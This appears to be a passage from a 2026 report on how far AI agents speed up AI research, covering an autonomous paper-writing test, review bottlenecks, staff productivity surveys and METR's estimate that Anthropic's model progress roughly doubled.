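Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, tested whether agents could handle an open-ended research question without human direction. They worked with researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. An agent received the central question of a paper, but not the paper or its findings, and had to write a publishable paper of its own. One of the original authors, who had already spent months on the same question, then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

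One of the two questions was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a tabular model receives in use differs from the data it was built on. For each question, the team gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, extra GPU credits, and full access to a computer and the web. The model ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and could start subagents and request AI reviews of its drafts.

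The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 and the one on tables 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to poorly motivated data and experiments, a lack of original contribution and hard-to-follow writing. The second agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

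The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete typeset papers. The team had to fix one bug in OpenClaw, but did none of the research engineering for the agents. Before seeing any results, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators were more accurate about the papers, giving them a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance.

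The agents' first ideas were good too, and both reviewers thought they resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered and dismissed six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 left, and never changed direction again. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

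The agents also received warnings that their papers were weak. Their own review subagent, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it also raised so many minor points that the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although fixing the problems required different data or a fresh start. Someone else had chosen the project's goal, but the agents still showed poor judgement in pursuing it. An automatic score would have hidden this failure, because the agents could have kept trying until the score rose.

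The AI reviews were also too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Anthropic's session success rates and next-step comparison rely on Claude models as judges, and OpenAI's success rates rely on a classifier. If those judges are similarly lenient, the published levels are too high, although constant leniency would affect the trends less.

Two papers are too few to support broad conclusions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, neither paper scored close to acceptance, so slightly kinder reviews would not have changed the outcome. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. The team published the expert reviews, and logs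 where confidentiality allowed, so that others could check the work.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. It found a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for a properly sized experiment. It made no original contribution either. The team couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Both companies have since released stronger models, so this mid-2026 result may already be out of date.

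The result is consistent with the companies' own figures. Level 4 on Anthropic's scale allows a person to correct the course, and OpenAI's researchers stepped in on over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the outside test, the team extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but never told an agent that its data were too weak or that it had given up on an idea too early. A supervisor could have written either comment in a minute, but only after reading enough of the agent's work to notice the problem. Nobody has tested how much such comments would have improved the papers.

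## Code review and human attention as limits on useful agents

However many agents a company runs, people still have to answer their questions, read their code and decide what to keep. The company can't expand the time people have for this as quickly as it can expand its computing power. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concluded that human attention was already "the bottleneck for agent output" at the company.

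The researchers drew on staffing records, logs of Claude use, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews, but ran no experiment. According to Exame's *Adeus, código júnior?* (2026), they acknowledge that the business was growing fast when employees took up agents, so AI may not have caused all of the rise in output. That caveat matters less for descriptive figures, such as how long agents wait.

### Waiting time and reading load

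Agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the figure correctly, but the summary above the article misstates it as 80% of delays.

Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and then needs a reply that takes its user five minutes to write. She can keep three agents going, answering each one every 15 minutes. If she opens ten sessions, each agent gets a reply only every 50 minutes, so it works for ten minutes and waits for 40, or 80% of the time. She still writes 12 replies an hour, and the ten agents together do no more work than the three did.

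But an agent would also wait 80% of the time if its user had only one session open and spent most of the day in meetings, and that user could easily run several more agents. The 80% figure doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff have no attention to spare, though the interviews suggest that many are close to the limit. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger.

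Hochstein (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because a waiting agent uses almost no computing power. But waiting does affect how to interpret the ratio of six agent-hours to one human hour. If agents were waiting for 80% of those six hours, they worked for only 1.2 hours. They probably worked longer than that, because the ratio leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes.

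Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words per minute. For non-technical staff as a whole, the answer was about half the working week. Hochstein gives the figures for several departments:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
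|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would get through a little over 2% of it. Much of this text, such as a script that the agent ran once or a draft that it replaced a minute later, probably doesn't need a reader. But nobody checks unfamiliar code that fast, so the part that does need a reader would take longer than calculated.

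### Supervision, meetings and hiring

Employees have responded by using Claude to manage other Claude agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts requests from other agents, performance reviews of agents, and a loop in which one agent checks another's output. Business Today reports that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. These figures measure shares of sessions, not working time. If total sessions doubled over the same months, meta-work sessions more than quadrupled.

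The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Anthropic tripled in size over that year, and larger companies usually need more meetings. Meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody, so the hiring of more people in non-technical roles can't fully explain the increase. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more conversation, but their data can't separate this effect from that of the company's growth.

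The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all its technical staff has fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025. A share can fall without any drop in numbers, so these figures don't establish that Claude replaced junior staff. For example, 27% of 100 hires and 9% of 300 hires would both be 27 people. Coverage of the study doesn't give the number of junior hires, but NDTV reports that technical hiring grew in absolute terms.

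According to Financial Express, around a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said in an April survey that they were hiring less because of AI. These managers may have meant that they were hiring fewer people than planned, since their departments were still growing.

A shortage of attention could produce the same hiring pattern even if agents replaced nobody. New junior engineers need guidance from senior colleagues, who are already busy with agents, while new senior engineers can give guidance. This would fit with Anthropic's hiring managers now giving more weight to autonomy and judgement. Hochstein worries about the longer term, because senior engineers start out as junior ones. If the whole industry stopped hiring juniors, it would eventually run short of people who can judge agents' work.

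### How review becomes the limit

Suppose a change to a company's code takes an engineer seven hours to write and a colleague one hour to review. Each change takes eight hours of labour, so the company gets five changes per engineer in a 40-hour week. Agents then start writing the code, and the engineer needs only an hour to describe the task and look over the result. Each change now takes two hours of labour, half of it review, and output rises to 20 changes per engineer per week.

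Better agents could bring the writing time down to nothing. Output would then reach 40 changes a week, with everyone reviewing full time, and more agents would add nothing. This ceiling is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. The ceiling is lower if agents' changes are harder to review:

| Hours to write | Hours to review | Changes per engineer per week |
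|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 0 | 2 | 20 |

When agents produce changes faster than people can review them, a company can let the changes queue, move people from writing code to reviewing it, review less carefully, or have another model do the reviewing.

How much extra code helps depends on whether it can make up for missing review. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. A low value means that one input is a poor replacement for the other. The economic model in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* has an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review. In a standard formula with that elasticity,

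output = (a × code⁻³ + (1 − a) × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

where a is the weight on code, and both inputs start at 1. If the weights are equal (an assumption for this example), doubling the code without adding any review raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. Doubling both inputs doubles output. With a weight of 0.8 on code, the ceiling is a gain of 71%, so the low elasticity implies a limit but doesn't fix its height.

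### Evidence from other software firms

Three studies of developers outside the frontier companies tested whether gains in writing code carry through to later stages.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using data from an analytics company. The data covered about 300 million work events up to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and task-tracker items. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and small trials took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all, assuming that all of them would have followed similar paths without the agents.

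Adopting agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved tracker items, which firms close once the code is in use. The estimated increase was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The items had not become larger either, judging by a machine learning estimate of how long each would take an engineer. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision.

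This is the most direct evidence for a review bottleneck, because Chen and Stratton observed the slower reviews and the missing output. They also found no significant effect on employment, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. But the estimates average over everyone at a firm that bought the tools, including engineers who hardly used them. Anthropic's engineers use agents far more heavily, so their gains should be larger. The bottleneck could also be worse there, because each reviewer has more code to check.

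In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied individual developers rather than firms. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with records of their AI use, and compared their activity before and after they started using each kind of tool. Code completion increased commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Together, the three kinds of tool increased the number of projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

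Developers therefore made more than twice as many commits per release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Some of those commits may have made each release better, which a count of releases wouldn't show. Matching also can't rule out that people adopted an agent because they were about to start a large project. That would probably inflate commits more than releases.

Counting releases works poorly as a measure of AI research. An open-source developer has to package and publish a release, whereas a researcher at Anthropic can use a new training script as soon as it runs. She skips some of the later stages but still has to decide whether to trust the result.

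*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions there were closer to a frontier company's. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

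Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the early-2025 level, but part of that rise happened across the whole company for other reasons. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The direction of this effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. Two alternative methods, which use only people who had not yet adopted as the comparison, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over months of use.

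Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at around half.

For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, there were 3,100 at the end. If these shares and the growth in volume start from roughly the same months, they imply:

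| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| With a human comment | 390 | 650 |
| With no human review | 110 | 990 |

People commented on more code than before, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

The company had largely avoided the bottleneck by requiring less human review, and the available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects, and code that will be hard to maintain. They also had no count of finished products, so the company may have had the same weak growth in output that Chen and Stratton found elsewhere.

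The limit could be looser at AI companies than at these firms for two reasons. Their codebases are young, and He and colleagues found that adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Their researchers also write many scripts that never go through formal review. But a small mistake in the code for a large training run can waste a lot of computing power without causing an obvious crash, which is a reason to check that code more carefully than the code for an ordinary web page.

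### Automated review and agents that wait for nobody

In June, Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't keep up with the code Claude generates. It had already introduced an automated Claude reviewer, which checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat website, claude.ai, if it had checked every change.

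That is a useful addition to human review, because all of these bugs had reached production despite whatever checks existed at the time. But the test doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers. Suppose a company's engineers write 100 serious bugs and human reviewers catch 70. Claude then finds ten of the remaining 30, so 20 reach production. Without the human reviewers, Claude would also have to catch 60 of the 70 bugs they used to find, or more bugs would reach production than with human review alone. Anthropic hasn't published what share of the bugs caught by human reviewers Claude would also catch, or how often it raises false alarms.

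Anthropic's engineers had also written the code in the test themselves. If Claude tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of the bugs in Claude's own code. Even if it caught a third of them, eight times as much code with the same number of bugs per line would still leave more than five times as many bugs as before.

Autonomous agents, which probably include some of the 30,000 on Anthropic's main platform, can work without waiting for a person. When a program can score their results, computing power or the supply of such tasks limits how many agents are useful. In other work, autonomy mostly postpones the need for human attention, because someone still has to read the result and may find that the agent went wrong in its first hour.

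Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the later bottlenecks too, Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Their results already point that way, since agents had about twice the effect of code completion on shipped software. Agents can prepare a whole pull request, while code completion speeds up only the typing. Even so, releases rose only 30% while commits rose 180%, so most of the bottleneck remains.

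### What remains unreviewed

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of their pull requests showed signs of AI use. Someone other than the author formally reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the code, which suggests that it came more from differences between contributors than from whether a pull request showed signs of AI use.

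The fall was much larger among contributors whom the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. About half of their pull requests had a human review in early 2024, but the rate later dropped below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%, so part of the drop came from projects entering or leaving the sample. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code, including code with no sign of AI use.

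Open-source projects more broadly show a similar lack of recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. Maintainers can read a change without commenting, so the share that nobody read is lower than 61%. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments that did exist. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI help had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, contributors with little stake in the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the reverse was true for human-only work.

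Formal review may well be stricter inside a frontier company than in a volunteer project, but outsiders can't check. Even if Anthropic disclosed how much of its code reaches production without human editing, outsiders still wouldn't know how much goes unread, because a reviewer can approve a change unedited after studying it closely or without reading it at all.

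## Staff productivity and the pace of AI progress

A claim that AI speeds up research can refer to how quickly someone finishes one task, how much that person produces, how much research the company produces, or how fast its new models improve. Engineers who merge eight times as much code, some of it unread, aren't necessarily improving their company's models eight times as fast. The scenarios depend on how fast the models improve, but most available figures measure how quickly people finish tasks or how much they produce.

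### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and the rest planning, reading results and meeting colleagues. With an agent, the coding goes ten times faster and takes 1.6 hours. Everything else still takes 24 hours, so she finishes her old week's work in 25.6 hours, which makes her 1.56 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the general formula. If a share p of the work runs s times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

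1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

With p = 0.4 and s = 10, this is 1 ÷ 0.64, or 1.56. Even an agent that coded instantly would only bring her to 1.67, because the other 24 hours of work would remain.

If experiments have to wait for chips, a company's research output grows less than its researchers' productivity. Suppose output depends equally on labour and computing power, so that doubling both doubles output, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.41, the square root of 2. If every researcher then becomes 1.56 times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 1.25.

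Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power each year, and faster researchers don't speed up that growth. If research findings account for two thirds of the improvement and larger training runs for one third, then producing findings 1.25 times as fast raises the overall pace of progress to ⅔ × 1.25 + ⅓, or about 1.17 times what it was.

| Quantity | Times the level without AI |
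|---|---|
| Speed on coding tasks | 10 |
| One researcher's output | 1.56 |
| The company's research output | 1.25 |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.17 |

These assumptions are only illustrative, but the result is close to an estimate from spring 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that this would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. It also reports Anthropic's own estimate that a fourfold gain in its researchers' productivity would less than double the pace. In the example, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.67 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take slightly more than a sixfold gain.

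The gains don't have to shrink at every step. One researcher's new tool may help a hundred colleagues, and an agent may let researchers run an experiment that nobody would have attempted by hand. People also change what they work on when part of their job becomes easier, which makes their own estimates of the gain hard to interpret.

### What Anthropic's staff report

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work and a productivity gain of 50%. They estimated that a year earlier the figures were 28% and 20%. Most said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, though some may have counted only work that needs no checking and others may have included work that needs a light check.

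By Amdahl's law, a 50% overall gain implies that the 59% of work involving Claude went about 2.3 times as fast. The figures for the year before imply a factor of about 2.5 on a much smaller share of the work. Taken at face value, the overall gain grew mainly because staff used Claude for more of their work, while the speedup on that work stayed about the same. This calculation treats the answers as shares of the time the work would have taken without Claude. If they are instead shares of current working time, the factor is 1.8, compared with 1.7 the year before, and the conclusion is the same.

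Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. That is about 16% of all their work, and it included documentation, extra tests and convenient but inessential tools. If none of this work had value, the 50% gain would fall to about 26%. Some of it was surely useful, so the gain in value was probably between 26% and 50%.

When Anthropic's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67%, which the company saw as rough support for the 50% figure. But the answers about time saved varied widely. Some people spent considerably more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

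By March 2026 the estimates were much higher. Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with their output using no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR had found that developers overestimate such gains. It still considered the overall claim plausible. Todd was more sceptical, describing the poll as informal and skewed towards the heaviest users of AI.

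In October 2026, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model put themselves at around 12 times their productivity without AI. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Date | Respondents | AI system | Reported output, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
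| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 | Not stated | 1.2 times |
| August 2025 | 132 | Up to Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 times |
| February 2026 | Fewer than 20 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) |
| March 2026 | 130 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times (median) |
| Mid-2026 | Not stated | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Not stated | Unreleased model | About 12 times |

The rows come from different groups answering different questions, so the table shows how staff impressions changed but can't give a growth rate.

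A twelvefold gain is hard to believe for a whole job, because it would mean finishing what used to be 40 hours of work in three hours and 20 minutes. Someone who used to spend four hours of that week in meetings that AI can't shorten could gain at most tenfold. The respondents may have been thinking mainly of the tasks they give to agents. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

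### Speed and value

To find out how much such estimates depend on how the question is asked, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. It asked them separately how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers (value).

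An agent can make a task much faster without adding much value. Suppose a researcher has an agent build an interactive chart of her data in one hour, 24 times faster than the three working days it would have taken her. If the chart is worth only about an hour of her time to the project, which is why she never made one before, she has gained almost nothing.

In METR's survey, the median reported speed gain was threefold. METR also asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. The medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2. This gap suggests that Anthropic's staff would also have given lower numbers if the company had asked about value. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including many they would not have bothered with before. Anthropic's March poll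 tried to limit this problem by specifying projects that staff would have worked on anyway.

METR had reasons to think that even the value estimates were too high. Its own employees, who know its research on overestimation, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while the response rate among its staff and their contacts was much higher.

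METR recommends that companies wanting to track research acceleration ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people using the tools.

Records of agent sessions avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff saved time by factors of roughly 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with Claude Code in January. It treated these factors as a soft upper limit on the true gain. If the person with the factor of 13 used Claude Code for tasks that had previously taken half their working time, their overall gain under Amdahl's law would be only a factor of 1.86.

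### What the trials found

The main reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them roughly 20% faster, so they overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

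The slowdown finding is out of date. The developers used tools from early 2025, before agents could work alone for hours, and knew their code so well that an assistant had less to offer. Their error in judging their own speed may have lasted longer, since better agents don't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without them. But an error of 40 points is too small to make the difference between a fourfold gain and no gain. It casts much more doubt on the 50% gain of August 2025 than on the claim that staff in 2026 were working considerably faster.

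METR's second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR later called the results unreliable. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, and the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI.

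Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 9.5 hours each and two take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If he withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial measures a fall from 80 hours to 76, or 5%.

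METR therefore considers its figures a probable lower limit on the time AI saved these developers. The trial doesn't support the large multiples that Anthropic's staff report, but it can't rule them out, because it ended before the 2026 models and missed many of the heaviest users of agents.

### A staff survey as safety evidence

Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence that its models are safe as well as useful. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

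In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey was little help in judging the risk. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", so that answer is no basis for calling a risk very low. Respondents could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. One table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

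Five of the 16 participants didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up only with those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But four had settled on "unlikely" and one had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that people may hesitate to defend an alarming answer in a personal conversation.

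METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. A model that can't replace a researcher could still do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people set the direction, and that alone might speed up AI progress enormously.

Anthropic's response is public only through METR's account. Anthropic said that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that the one who never answered "was clearly answering something different". It also gave METR more evidence, including benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR published two versions of its review. The second omits the complaint about the miscounted answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model and months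 of public use without credible reports of automated research.

The follow-ups also affect comparisons between models. Todd describes a later survey in which one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. He wrote that nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6, but that count was taken after Anthropic's follow-ups, while the Mythos Preview answers came before any follow-ups. The initial answers to this question show no rise, with five out of 16 for Opus 4.6 and five out of 18 for Mythos Preview.

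### Experiments per researcher at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a measure closer to a company's research output, the number of experiments per active experimenter. This number rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that Codex use rose alongside it, but also that the company's available computing power had grown significantly since 2025.

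More computing power could produce the same rise without any help from agents. Suppose a group has enough chips for each researcher to run 10 experiments a month. If the company doubles the chips, each can run 20, even if nobody prepares experiments any faster. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to report experiments per unit of computing power, or compare heavy and light agent users who had the same amount of computing power.

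Computing power is a less complete explanation because August was a record month for experiments even though OpenAI had sharply cut the computing power for reinforcement learning after the security incident in July. Researchers may have switched to other kinds of experiment or run smaller ones, and agents make it easier to set up many small experiments. A ten-minute test and a month-long training run each count as one experiment, so the count could rise without the research producing more useful findings.

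### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company had not measured a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its development work. It added that the model was far from able to substitute for the company's researchers and engineers.

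On this wording, a doubling has to last and come from AI. Suppose a company's models normally gain ten points a year on some index, and one unusually large training run adds another nine. Progress that year is 1.9 times the normal rate, but it returns to ten points the next year. A new training method that people invented could raise the rate for longer, but the increase wouldn't be attributable to AI.

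Anthropic was less certain in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and confidential versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the confidential version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the confidential version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Roughly two" would have been a fairer public summary.

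The company's position then changed within a few days in November, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes:

| Date | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | No sustained doubling due to AI |
| 2 November | First amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
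| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | The company has met it |

The last two entries don't contradict each other. The system card assesses a single existing model, while Anthropic said it based its decision in the second amendment on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Since September, Anthropic had moved from asking whether the doubling had happened to asking whether it was about to, so the change doesn't mean that it measured a sudden jump in those seven weeks. Looking ahead is sensible for a safety policy because safeguards take time to prepare, but it makes the announcement a forecast, which is weaker evidence about the pace so far than a measurement would be.

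### METR's estimate of the pace

The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from mid-August. They examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

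METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

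METR's estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released, which finished training between July and October. This is why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a figure that left out the newest models. Outsiders who plot only the public models will therefore see less acceleration than METR did.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Eighty percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. At that share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate for AI alone to double it. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's view that current models have not met the threshold, though METR's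 range extends well past 2.25.

Ajeya Cotra, who is also at METR, reads it differently. She thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to a comment about her colleagues' work quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Her view holds only if the true figure is above the central estimate or if the threshold is read more loosely on how much of the doubling must come from AI.

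Under the assumptions in this section's opening example, AI would have to make each researcher a little over four times as productive to raise the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. A twelvefold gain would raise it to about 2.6 times. The fourfold figure from the March staff poll therefore fits METR's estimate better than the twelvefold figure from the October poll, but the calculation is too rough to rule out either.

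Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. In a reply that ETV Bharat published in full, he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it's "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

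### The dispute over whether progress has sped up

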